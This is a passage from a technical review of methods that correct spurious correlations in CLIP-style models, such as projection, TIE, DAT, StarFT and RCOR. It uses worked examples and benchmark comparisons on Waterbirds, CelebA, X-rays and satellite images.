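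1. It asks a language model for the spurious differences between the classes, and separately for their true characteristics. For Waterbirds, the first answer might be "water background" and "land background", and the second "short beak" and "long beak".
2. It encodes each pair of phrases and takes the difference between the two vectors as a direction.
3. It removes the image's component along each spurious direction and rescales the image to length one.
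4. It adds the image's component along each helpful direction a second time, which doubles it.
5. It compares the result with the class texts as usual.

In the example, the image is at (0.96, −0.28) after the third step. If the helpful direction is (1, 0), the fourth step moves it to (1.92, −0.28), and its score for "waterbird" rises from 0.35 to 0.93.

Adila and colleagues prove that the spurious component shrinks towards zero as the language model's phrases match the real cue more precisely, but the theorem can't establish whether the phrases are good. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 27.3% to 45.2%, but average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.9%. With ALIGN, another model trained on image-text pairs, worst-group accuracy fell from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%. The method did better on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose by 6 to 8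 points for three of the four models and fell by 2.5 for the fourth.

### Rotating instead of projecting

Projection can also have side effects on cues that nobody named. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, point out that it shortens a vector v, and that cosine similarity then makes up for the lost length. If P is the projection onto the removed directions, similarities to anything at right angles to them grow by a factor of

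‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖

A search text might have the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), where the axes stand for "indoors", "outdoors" and a breed of dog. Its indoor component of 0.6 biases the search towards indoor pictures. Projecting out both background axes leaves (0, 0, 0.8), which raises the cosine similarity to the breed from 0.8 to 1.0.

Their alternative, WRING, keeps the length and turns the vector until it is equally similar to every background:

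v − Pv + ‖Pv‖w

Here w is the unit vector in the span of the background directions that is equally similar to each of them. In the example, w is (0.71, 0.71, 0), so the text moves to (0.42, 0.42, 0.8). It is now equally similar to indoors and outdoors, and its similarity to the breed is still 0.8. WRING can't be applied to the bird example as it stands, because water and land are exact opposites there, and the only vector in their span that is equally similar to both is the zero vector. Real text vectors for two backgrounds are not opposites.

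The growth factor multiplies every candidate's similarity equally, so on its own it can't change which picture ranks first. The ranking can change because the breed now accounts for more of the differences between pictures. That would also happen with WRING if all the pictures were equally similar to w, so the case for rotation rests mainly on the experiments.

Gerych and colleagues corrected image searches for bias in one attribute, such as gender, and measured how this changed the mix of another attribute, such as race, among the top-ranked pictures. WRING changed the second attribute's mix considerably less than projection did, on pictures of faces and of dogs and with three CLIP models. *BendVLM* (2024) had already reported that projecting out gender raised a measure of racial imbalance in searches for hair colours from 0.606 to 0.826, a case of the problem seen in trained networks on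 UrbanCars.

WRING's advantage over projection is smaller in classification. For hair colour classification on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 72.78% without correction, 78.89% with projection and 80.56% with WRING. For groups defined by age, skin tone or nose shape, which neither correction targeted, projection lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.3 points and WRING by 0.7 to 1.8. WRING needs either the names of the groups or a set of images labelled by group, and the labelled images worked better. The paper has no results on Waterbirds.

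### Shifting every image with the same background

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, object that projection distorts the distribution of the image vectors. Their method, TIE, subtracts the same vector from every image that has the same background, so the distances between those images stay as they were:

1. It encodes a text for each background and rescales it to length one.
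2. For each background, it computes the average component of the images along that text vector.
3. It subtracts this average amount, in that direction, from every image with that background.

In the example, suppose the text embedding for a land background is (−0.28, −0.96). The waterbird on land has a component of 0.60 along this vector and the landbird on land has 0.94, so the average is 0.77 if the two are equally common. Subtracting 0.77 times the text vector from each image embedding moves the waterbird to (0.82, −0.06), where it scores 0.44 for "waterbird". The landbird moves to (−0.38, −0.06) and is still classified correctly.

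The shift is the same for all land pictures, so it changes their "waterbird" scores by one fixed amount and their "landbird" scores by another. With two classes, TIE is therefore equivalent to setting a separate decision threshold for each background.

TIE therefore tolerates a badly estimated direction. With land at (−0.6, −0.8) and water at (0.6, 0.8), projection destroys the class signal, but TIE still classifies every image in the example correctly. TIE is much more sensitive to a wrong background label. If it treats the waterbird on land as a water picture and uses the original estimate (0.28, 0.96), the image moves to (0.38, −1.54) and its score for "waterbird" drops from −0.28 to −1.00.

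On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, TIE reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.82%, but this version receives the true background of every test image. TIE\*, a variant in which CLIP infers the background from the texts, reached 61.60%. In a test with the smaller ViT-B/32, Lu and colleagues trained a separate network on 1,000 labelled images to recognize backgrounds, which brought the result close to that obtained with the true labels.

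Lu and colleagues also compare TIE with RoboShot's projection in theory, and conclude that projection wins only if the estimated direction is almost perfect. In their model, the averages of the classes and the backgrounds are at +1 and −1, and the analysis uses a variance of one. Their formula for projection, however, uses the wrong spread for the scores after projecting. With the right one, and the text vectors of the running example, the worst-group accuracies are:

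| Estimated direction | No correction | TIE | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.28, 0.96) | 42% | 69% | 75% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 42% | 73% | No class signal left |

Projection can therefore do better with a direction that is 16 degrees off. In practice, TIE clearly outperformed RoboShot across 36 pairs of background texts, which may mean that real texts often give poor directions. But TIE also had the true background labels in that comparison, which RoboShot lacked.

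### Picking the prompt with the widest gap

SAGE needs no information about the cue. For each image, Ye and colleagues compute the gap between the highest and lowest class scores under each of 80 prompt templates. By default, SAGE classifies the image with the template that has the largest gap.

SAGE can choose a template that gives the wrong answer, because with two classes the gap is the size of the difference between the scores, regardless of which class scores higher. Suppose one template puts "waterbird" and "landbird" at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another puts them at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so it encodes only the background. For the waterbird on land, the first template gives 0.6 and −0.6, which is the right answer with a gap of 1.2. The second gives −0.8 and 0.8, which is the wrong answer, but SAGE would choose it because its gap is 1.6.

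Ye and colleagues support the method with a theorem that a model with multimodal spurious bias favours the wrong class. The proof assumes, from the definition of the bias, that the correct class has a probability close to zero given the image, which is already most of the conclusion. The theorem also fits the method awkwardly, because the biased model in the proof clearly prefers the wrong class, while the argument for choosing a large gap assumes that a biased prompt makes the two classes almost equally likely.

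SAGE could still work if confident errors were rare among the templates, and on CelebA there is some evidence for this. Templates with larger gaps tended to have higher worst-group accuracy with all five models tested, and SAGE beat both a random template and the average of all 80. Waterbirds is more mixed:

| Model, Waterbirds | Default prompt | Random template | All 80 averaged | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
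| CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 45.8% | 48.4% | 41.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 34.2% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 39.6% | 33.3% | 47.8% |

With ViT-L/14, SAGE gained 20.2 points on the worst group, but a template drawn at random gained 12.0. More than half of SAGE's gain may therefore come from replacing a default prompt that works poorly on this dataset.

### Comparing images with labelled references

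Density-Aware Translation, or DAT, starts from the uneven density of CLIP's embeddings. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues want to know whether an image is typical of a group, such as waterbirds on land, as well as whether it resembles the group's text. DAT does the following:

1. For each group, it selects n reference images whose average is close to the group's average.
2. It finds the k reference images nearest to the test image. It divides the test image's distance to its k-th neighbour by the same distance for each of those references, and averages the ratios. The result, D, is near 1 for a typical member of the group and larger for an outlier.
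3. It computes the cosine similarity s between the test image and a text for the group, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land", and replaces it with s / D^λ.
4. For each class, it also averages the corrected group scores with the plain score for the class name. It picks the class with the highest score of either kind.

Suppose an image of a waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.24 to the text for its own group and 0.25 to the text for landbirds on land. Among the waterbirds on land, its D is 1.00. Among the landbirds on land, its distance to its tenth neighbour is 0.63, compared with 0.60 for the reference images, so its D is 1.05. With λ = 10, the score for landbirds on land falls to 0.25 / 1.05¹⁰ = 0.15, while the score for waterbirds on land stays at 0.24. A 5% difference in D outweighs a difference in similarity of up to 63%, so at this setting the distances to the reference images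 can easily reverse the ranking given by the text similarities.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues show that the correction restores the term that cosine similarity leaves out, assuming that the logarithm of D falls in proportion to the rise in the logarithm of the group's density, apart from a limited error. When they tested ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, most of the gain remained after they replaced D with a cruder measure based on the same images, the plain distance to the tenth neighbour. Worst-group accuracy was then 71.49%, compared with 75.08% for the full method and 41.37% without correction.

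On Waterbirds, DAT takes 56 reference images per group from the training set, including every training image of a waterbird on land. A variant, DAT\*, uses CLIP to infer the background of the reference images but still sorts them by their class labels. With 15% of the references in the wrong group, worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 was 83.65%, about the same as with clean labels.

### The methods side by side

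The table shows Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. "Ideal words", a method by Trager and colleagues, averages the vectors of texts that pair a class with each background. If "waterbird on water" were at (0.6, 0.8) and "waterbird on land" at (0.6, −0.8), the average would be (0.6, 0), which has no background component.

| Method | Information beyond the class names | Worst group | Average |
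|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 31.93% | 83.72% |
| RoboShot | A language model's answers | 45.17% | 64.43% |
| Calibrated projection | Names of the backgrounds | 58.86% | 86.31% |
| TIE\* | Names of the backgrounds, unlabelled images | 61.60% | 78.98% |
| Ideal words | Names of the backgrounds | 64.17% | 87.67% |
| TIE | As TIE\*, plus the true background of each test image | 78.82% | 84.12% |
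| DAT\* | Names of the backgrounds, images with class labels | 79.75% | 87.87% |
| DAT | Names of the backgrounds, images with class and background labels | 83.33% | 89.57% |

The largest increase in the table, from 64% to 79%, occurs where the methods begin to use labels for individual images. Among the methods that don't use these labels, the simple averaging of ideal words did best on both measures.

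Another simple correction did slightly better on the worst group. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues wrote prompts that name both the bird and the background, which on their own lowered worst-group accuracy to 10.44%. They then centred the image vectors and the text vectors by subtracting each set's average, which raised accuracy with the same type of prompt to 66.51% without any group labels. Much of what the more elaborate methods correct may therefore be a general offset between images and texts.

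The ranking of the methods changes with the encoder. For ResNet-50, some rows of the 2026 table are internally inconsistent, but the figures in Lu and colleagues' own paper are consistent. There, calibrated projection reached 64.80%, ahead of TIE at 52.96%, while TIE\* at 34.11% and RoboShot at 26.61% were both below the uncorrected 35.36%. DAT also fell slightly below the uncorrected model on CelebA with ViT-B/32, with a worst-group accuracy of 78.53% compared with 78.89%, while TIE reached 82.63%.

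The wording of the background texts matters about as much as the choice of method. Lu and colleagues tried three phrasings with ViT-B/32. Calibrated projection scored from 54.99% to 67.14% and TIE\* from 56.14% to 67.60%, and the better method depended on the phrasing.

Papers also report different baselines for the same model. For uncorrected ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues report 27.3%, Ye and colleagues 27.6%, Lu and colleagues 31.93%, and Chuang and colleagues 45.3%. Different prompts or copies of the model could explain this. The corrected figures vary too. TIE\* has 61.60% in its own paper but 39.1% in Ye and colleagues' comparison. SAGE's 47.8% therefore can't be ranked against the table, and a gain of a few points between papers is little evidence that one method works better.

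### X-rays and satellite pictures

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also ran tests on chest X-rays and satellite images. In the COVID-19 dataset, BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, has to recognize pneumonia on chest X-rays, and the spurious cue is the patient's gender. The satellite dataset, FMoW, has 62 types of building and land use, and the spurious cue is the region of the world.

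| Method | X-rays, worst group | X-rays, average | Satellite, worst group | Satellite, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44.83% | 61.81% | 18.06% | 26.02% |
| RoboShot | 32.75% | 53.10% | 10.88% | 19.79% |
| Calibrated projection | 44.83% | 51.72% | 19.45% | 26.11% |
| TIE\* | 50.22% | 61.08% | 19.84% | 26.65% |
| TIE | 52.17% | 62.50% | 20.19% | 26.62% |
| DAT\* | 72.41% | 74.30% | 18.63% | 29.56% |
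| DAT | 65.22% | 75.69% | 27.75% | 31.19% |

DAT\* beat DAT on the worst group of X-rays although it had less information, which suggests that the groups are small. Percentages such as 65.22% (15 out of 23) and 72.41% (21 out of 29) fit this, so a single X-ray may shift the result by several points. The gain over the methods without labelled images is much larger than that, but DAT also had 40 labelled reference X-rays for each of the four groups.

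On the satellite pictures, corrections that use only text and unlabelled images raised worst-group accuracy by about two points at most, and RoboShot lowered it. The model's average accuracy was only 26%, so it probably has larger sources of error than the region. DAT raised worst-group accuracy by almost ten points, using 50 reference images per group. If each combination of type and region has its own set, as the algorithm specifies, this requires up to 15,500 labelled images.

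In medical use, corrections can do harm that average accuracy does not show. Lu and colleagues tested corrections on a dataset of skin lesions in which coloured patches accompany benign cases. Calibrated projection raised average accuracy from 70.21% to 72.54% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.21% to 21.43%. TIE raised worst-group accuracy to 65.87%, and TIE\* raised it to 61.11%.

### What still counts as zero-shot

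The papers on calibrated projection, RoboShot, TIE, SAGE and DAT all call their methods zero-shot. If the term means choosing among classes without labelled examples of them, DAT and DAT\* aren't zero-shot, because both look up labelled examples of every class each time they classify an image. "Few-shot without training" would be a better description, at least on Waterbirds.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that the method is still zero-shot because the references never change the model's weights and the model wasn't trained on images from the target dataset. They add that the competing methods aren't strictly zero-shot either. TIE's published code computes its average shifts from the dataset's training images, and a variant of RoboShot needs unlabelled training images and a small labelled validation set. These are fair points about consistency, but TIE\*'s images have no class labels,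 and a zero-shot classifier is supposed to work without class labels.

TIE itself uses no class labels, so it satisfies the definition, but it needs the true background of each picture when it is used. Someone would have to supply that by hand or train a second classifier to predict it. For a system that sorts new photographs on its own, 61.60% is the more relevant figure.

Tuning can also introduce a hidden reliance on labels. DAT uses λ = 10 on Waterbirds, the X-rays and the satellite pictures but λ = 1 on CelebA, and DAT\* uses λ = 1 on Waterbirds. The number of neighbours and the size of the reference sets vary too. The method outperformed TIE on Waterbirds over a wide range of settings, so the tuning probably doesn't explain the whole result. But a user with a new dataset and no labels would have no way to choose between λ = 1 and λ = 10.

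DAT most needs to be compared with other methods that use the same reference images. On Waterbirds, it uses 224 images, with equal numbers from all four groups, so the background does not predict the type of bird. A small classifier trained on those 224 vectors, or a rule that picks the class of the nearest references and ignores the text, would have the same advantage. If either reached 83% on the worst group, DAT's result should be credited to the balanced labels rather than to the correction for density.

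## Retraining against shortcuts, and what it costs

Retraining can do more than correcting a model's vectors after training, because the encoders can learn to recognize the object better as well as rely less on the misleading cue. But the new training data has its own spurious cues, and a model retrained for one set of classes may get worse at others.

### How fine-tuning adds shortcuts

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The usual method trains CLIP's image encoder and an output layer on class labels. Another method, FLYP, keeps CLIP's contrastive loss and turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a husky".

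If most of the huskies in the fine-tuning images are on snow, the text vector for "husky" moves towards snow, as it does in CLIP's original training. The risk can be greater in fine-tuning because the captions name only the class, whereas web captions are more varied and web pictures show more combinations of objects and backgrounds.

In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 model on ImageNet and tested it on Waterbirds without training on any of that dataset's images. Fine-tuning with FLYP lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 21.5%, although average accuracy stayed at about 87%. Standard fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy slightly, to 27.1%, so fine-tuning doesn't always strengthen this shortcut. The damage can be much greater when the training data is heavily skewed, as in the ColoredCOCO experiment.

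Earlier remedies often relied on group labels, as group DRO does, or retrained only a small part of the model. Deep feature reweighting, for example, retrains the last layer on data in which the cue doesn't predict the class. In 2022, Zhang and Ré proposed a contrastive adapter, a small network trained on top of CLIP's embeddings. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues) retrained CLIP's final projection without group labels. The method finds training images that the model gets wrong, then moves their embeddings towards the average of the correct class and away from the averages of the others. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 25.7% for zero-shot CLIP, 65.9% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's features, 86.9% for the adapter and 88.2% for the retrained projection.

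### StarFT: holding the response to spurious words steady

StarFT tries to prevent new shortcuts during fine-tuning. It works as follows:

1. It asks a language model for types of spurious cue in photographs, such as background and texture, and then for matching phrases, such as "in the snow".
2. It gives each training picture a second caption with a random phrase added, such as "a photo of a husky on the beach".
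3. It compares each picture with the second captions of pictures from other classes, using both the model in training and a frozen copy of the original. It penalises differences between their results.

Let vᵢ be the vector of picture i and sⱼ the vector of picture j's second caption. The model in training assigns caption j the probability

qᵢⱼ = e^(vᵢ·sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(vᵢ·sₖ/τ)

where j and k run only over pictures whose class differs from that of picture i. If q̃ᵢⱼ is the original model's probability, the penalty for a batch of N pictures is

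L_Star = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ q̃ᵢⱼ log(q̃ᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

and the full loss is

L = L_C + λ L_Star

Here L_C is CLIP's contrastive loss on the normal captions. On ImageNet, λ starts at 0.5 and decreases during training.

Suppose the batch contains a picture of a husky on snow and two captions from other classes, "a photo of a camel in the snow" and "a photo of a sofa on the beach". The original model gives the captions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If fine-tuning strengthens the model's response to snow and changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the probabilities stay the same, the penalty is zero.

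The table shows the results for ViT-B/16. The altered versions of ImageNet include drawings and photographs that earlier networks misclassified.

| Fine-tuning on ImageNet | ImageNet | Four altered versions, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 59.5% | 25.9% | 87.1% |
| Class labels | 81.3% | 59.1% | 27.1% | 85.6% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% | 21.5% | 87.2% |
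| StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% | 40.2% | 90.1% |

StarFT beat the original model by 14.3 points on the worst group, even though its penalty doesn't reward a model for losing a shortcut the original already had. This may be because training on ImageNet's many bird classes improved the model's recognition of birds, while the penalty kept its response to backgrounds from growing too.

The spurious phrases seem to matter little on the altered versions of ImageNet. When Kim and colleagues added random words to the captions instead, average accuracy rose from FLYP's 60.6% to 63.8%, compared with 64.2% for an otherwise identical version with the spurious phrases. The version with random words therefore achieved almost nine tenths of the gain without naming any cue. They didn't report this comparison for Waterbirds, where the phrases might matter more.

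StarFT also helped little on iWildCam, where the test pictures come from cameras in places not seen during fine-tuning. It scored 37.1%, compared with 36.6% for FLYP.

### SupER: guidance from a broader class

If every waterbird in the training data is on water and every landbird is on land, the labels fit a bird classifier and a background classifier equally well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, resolve this ambiguity by naming a broader class that covers all the labels, in this case "bird". Their method, SupER, trains a new classifier as follows:

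1. An image encoder converts each picture into two sets of features. The encoder trains together with a decoder that reconstructs the picture, using a loss that encourages the features to vary independently.
2. CLIP produces a map M of the regions that match "a bird". The map 1 − M then marks everything else.
3. Two classifiers learn to predict "waterbird" or "landbird", one from each set of features. Training penalises ‖M − R‖² + ‖(1 − M) − B‖², where R and B are maps of the regions that the two classifiers rely on.
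4. At test time, SupER uses only the classifier whose features match the bird.

CLIP may associate "waterbird" with water, but the word "bird" applies to both classes, so it can't favour either one. CLIP therefore helps locate the bird without affecting which label it gets.

The table compares SupER with other methods on the standard Waterbirds data and on a version in which the background of every training image matches the bird. All the methods use ResNet-50 image encoders.

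| Method | 95% matching, worst group | 95% matching, average | 100% matching, worst group | 100% matching, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 41.6% | – | 47.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 70.2% | – | 48.8% | – |
| Ordinary classifier | 64.9% | 90.7% | 46.4% | 74.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 93.2% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 87.3% | 79.7% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary classifier, backgrounds removed | 85.6% | – | 83.0% | – |

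SupER's advantage is largest when the background always matches the bird in the training data. Group DRO can do little in that case, because there are no waterbirds on land to give more weight to. SupER came within 3.3 points of a classifier that saw no backgrounds in training or testing. When the background matched in 95% of the training data, group DRO did better than SupER on both measures, and SupER's average was 3.4 points below that of the ordinary classifier.

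SupER doesn't need background labels for its training pictures. To match earlier work, however, Liu and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy peaked on a validation set, and measuring that accuracy requires background labels. The 79.7% therefore doesn't show how SupER would perform without any group labels.

The broader class also has to be specific enough. On pictures of dog breeds, replacing "dog" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.8 points. Because the guidance separates regions of a picture, it should help less when the cue belongs to the object itself, as gender does in CelebA.

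### SCISSOR: breaking up clusters

In *SCISSOR*, Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) argue that a whole region of the embedding space can act as a shortcut. If all the food reviews in a training set are positive, a classifier may learn to label anything near "food" as positive, even a complaint about ice cream.

SCISSOR groups the training examples by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and looks for clusters in which one label dominates. It then trains a small network on top of a frozen encoder to rearrange the embeddings. For a positive review of soup, it might select these three examples:

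- a positive review of bread, from the same cluster
- a positive review of a sofa, from another cluster
- a negative review of a desk

It forms triplets from the four reviews and applies the loss

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2)

where d is the cosine distance, and a should end up closer to p than to n. Most of the triplets bring positive reviews together and move the negative one away. One triplet instead requires the soup review to be closer to the sofa review than to the bread review, which breaks up the food cluster.

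The table compares SCISSOR with an ordinary classifier and with a triplet loss that uses only the labels. ViT and Swin are image encoders, and the others are language models.

| Encoder and data | Ordinary classifier | Triplet loss, labels only | SCISSOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, chest X-rays | 72.4% | 82.1% | 83.9% |
| Swin, chest X-rays | 84.5% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 81.2% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
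| RoBERTa, Yelp reviews | 75.8% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| LLaMA 3.2, Yelp reviews | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

SCISSOR gained 11.5 points with ViT, but the plain triplet loss alone gained 9.7. With RoBERTa, the clusters added only 0.1 points over the plain loss. The test also favours SCISSOR because Yang and colleagues based it on the method's own definition of a shortcut. They trained on clusters with uneven labels and tested on clusters with balanced ones.

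The clusters may not represent topics such as food, either. Yang and colleagues measured how well the clusters matched topics using the adjusted Rand index, which can't exceed 1, but reported values as high as 2.44. If these are percentages, the clusters hardly matched the topics.

### Does the model still work on new classes?

A gain on Waterbirds doesn't show that a model can still classify anything else. SupER and SCISSOR both produce classifiers with fixed labels, so a user can't add a class by naming it. SCISSOR also rearranges the embeddings, which could harm zero-shot classification, since that works only if pictures of soup stay close to each other and to the word "soup". Neither method was tested on classes absent from its training data, so their results show only that they improve trained classifiers.

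StarFT keeps both of CLIP's encoders, so it still accepts new class names. Kim and colleagues tested it on four other image datasets of everyday objects, without training on them. Average accuracy was 86.7% for the original CLIP, 85.0% after FLYP and 87.3% after StarFT. This suggests that StarFT preserved zero-shot ability, but ImageNet already includes many of the same objects, such as dogs and airplanes. A stricter test would exclude the objects that are also in ImageNet.

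Tian and colleagues ran a stricter test on 11 datasets. They fine-tuned CLIP on 16 pictures for each of half the classes and tested it on the other half. Their method, SAS, adds a task to existing ways of fine-tuning a small part of CLIP:

1. GPT-4V, a multimodal language model, lists what the training pictures of a class show and which items are parts of the object.
2. A linear model estimates how much each item affects the classification. SAS treats an outside item as spurious if it matters at least as much as the least important part of the object.
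3. An image generator produces pictures of the spurious items alone, such as streetlights for the class "vehicle". Training then includes the task of telling vehicles from streetlights.

The table shows average accuracy on the held-out classes for three of the fine-tuning methods, calculated from the results for each dataset. CLIP scored 74.2% on these classes before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning method | Without SAS | With SAS |
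|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | 71.7% | 73.5% |
| PromptSRC | 76.1% | 77.7% |
| CPL | 78.0% | 80.9% |

CoCoOp made CLIP worse on new classes, and SAS recovered most of the loss. The other two methods already improved on CLIP, and SAS added to their gains. SAS raised PromptSRC's ImageNet accuracy from 63.1% to 68.6% on test pictures that came from classes used in training and lacked the spurious items. PromptSRC's accuracy on all test pictures rose only from 72.5% to 73.8%, as one would expect if SAS mainly reduced reliance on those items.

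The benefit doesn't seem to come only from having more training pictures. In a separate comparison, generated pictures of the real classes raised average accuracy on new classes by 0.6 points, while the same number of pictures of spurious items raised it by 3.4. But two of the three baselines in that comparison were lower than in the main results, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### What the cues were worth

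Removing spurious cues can also lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. The zero-shot methods DCLIP and CuPL use a language model to describe each class. Its description of what a mountain bike looks like may include trees and a road as well as wheels.

Tian and colleagues removed such attributes from the descriptions and tested both methods on seven datasets. They report that DCLIP's average accuracy fell by 0.74 points, to 62.49%, and CuPL's by 0.89 points, to 63.45%. The averages in their table are about three points higher than these figures, but the drops are nearly the same. DCLIP's descriptions had improved on plain class names by only 1.16 points, so removing the spurious attributes eliminated almost two thirds of that gain.

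Trees help identify a mountain bike as long as mountain bikes usually appear near trees. Part of the loss could also come from averaging over fewer descriptions. Removing the same number of core attributes would show how much.

The same kind of removal had the opposite effect in fine-tuning. When Tian and colleagues removed spurious attributes from the descriptions that CPL used in training, average accuracy on new classes over four datasets rose from 65.30% to 67.66%. Accuracy on the training classes also rose slightly, from 75.79% to 76.18%. A likely reason is that training strengthens the model's reliance on these attributes, which may not suit the new classes.

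Whether a correction is worthwhile depends on how often the usual correlations fail. Suppose it lowers accuracy by one point on pictures with the usual background and raises it by 20 points on pictures with an unusual one. Overall accuracy improves only if more than one picture in 21, or about 5%, has an unusual background. A user who cares most about the rare pictures might accept the correction even if it lowers overall accuracy.

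### Modelling object and context separately

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, try to avoid this trade-off by classifying the object and the whole picture separately. Their method, RCOR, can use an existing model without fine-tuning, so it still accepts any class names. It works as follows:

1. A detector draws boxes around possible objects without knowing the classes. Each box k gets a score wₖ for how likely it is to contain an object.
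2. The classifier labels each cropped box with confidence pₖ, and RCOR selects the box with the largest wₖpₖ.
3. The classifier also labels the whole picture, with confidence p_F. RCOR uses the selected box's label if its wₖpₖ is larger than w₁p_F, where w₁ is the highest object score in the picture. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole picture.

Suppose a picture shows a cheetah on snow and the detector finds one box, with a score of 0.5. The classifier labels the crop "cheetah" with 80% confidence and the whole picture "snow leopard" with 60% confidence. Multiplying each confidence by 0.5 gives 0.40 for "cheetah" and 0.30 for "snow leopard", so RCOR outputs "cheetah".

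The table shows results for SigLIP 2 without fine-tuning. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier networks misclassified, and Hard ImageNet contains classes with strong links between object and background.

| Test | Whole picture | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Hard ImageNet | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| CounterAnimal, common backgrounds | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
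| CounterAnimal, rare backgrounds | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |

Using only the object lowered accuracy by five points on ImageNet, and the combined method recovered the loss. On ImageNet-A, the combined method beat both of its parts. Hard ImageNet was an exception, which Janouskova and colleagues attribute to poor bounding boxes. When they gave the detector the correct class name, the combined method did better than using the whole picture there too.

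On CounterAnimal, SigLIP 2's accuracy was 9.5 points lower on rare backgrounds than on common ones with whole pictures, and 7.9 points lower with only the cropped object. This is consistent with most of the drop having causes other than the background, although the rectangular crops still include some of it.

Cropping removes the background, but it also makes the object larger. With a supervised network, RCOR's object crops raised accuracy by 13.6 points on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of household objects in unusual positions and places. Cropping the centre of every picture raised it by 11.8 points. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that some of the combined method's gain may also come from averaging out errors between two predictions.

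RCOR's rule can also fail when a shortcut makes the classifier very confident. If the classifier were 95% confident that the whole cheetah picture showed a snow leopard, the product would be 0.475 and RCOR would give the wrong answer. This kind of failure can lower accuracy substantially, as it did on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dog breeds whose backgrounds change between training and testing. A network fine-tuned on the whole pictures scored 37.9% and one fine-tuned on the cropped dogs scored 94.3%, but combining the two gave only 83.0%. SigLIP 2, with no fine-tuning on the skewed data, scored 95.3% on the whole pictures.
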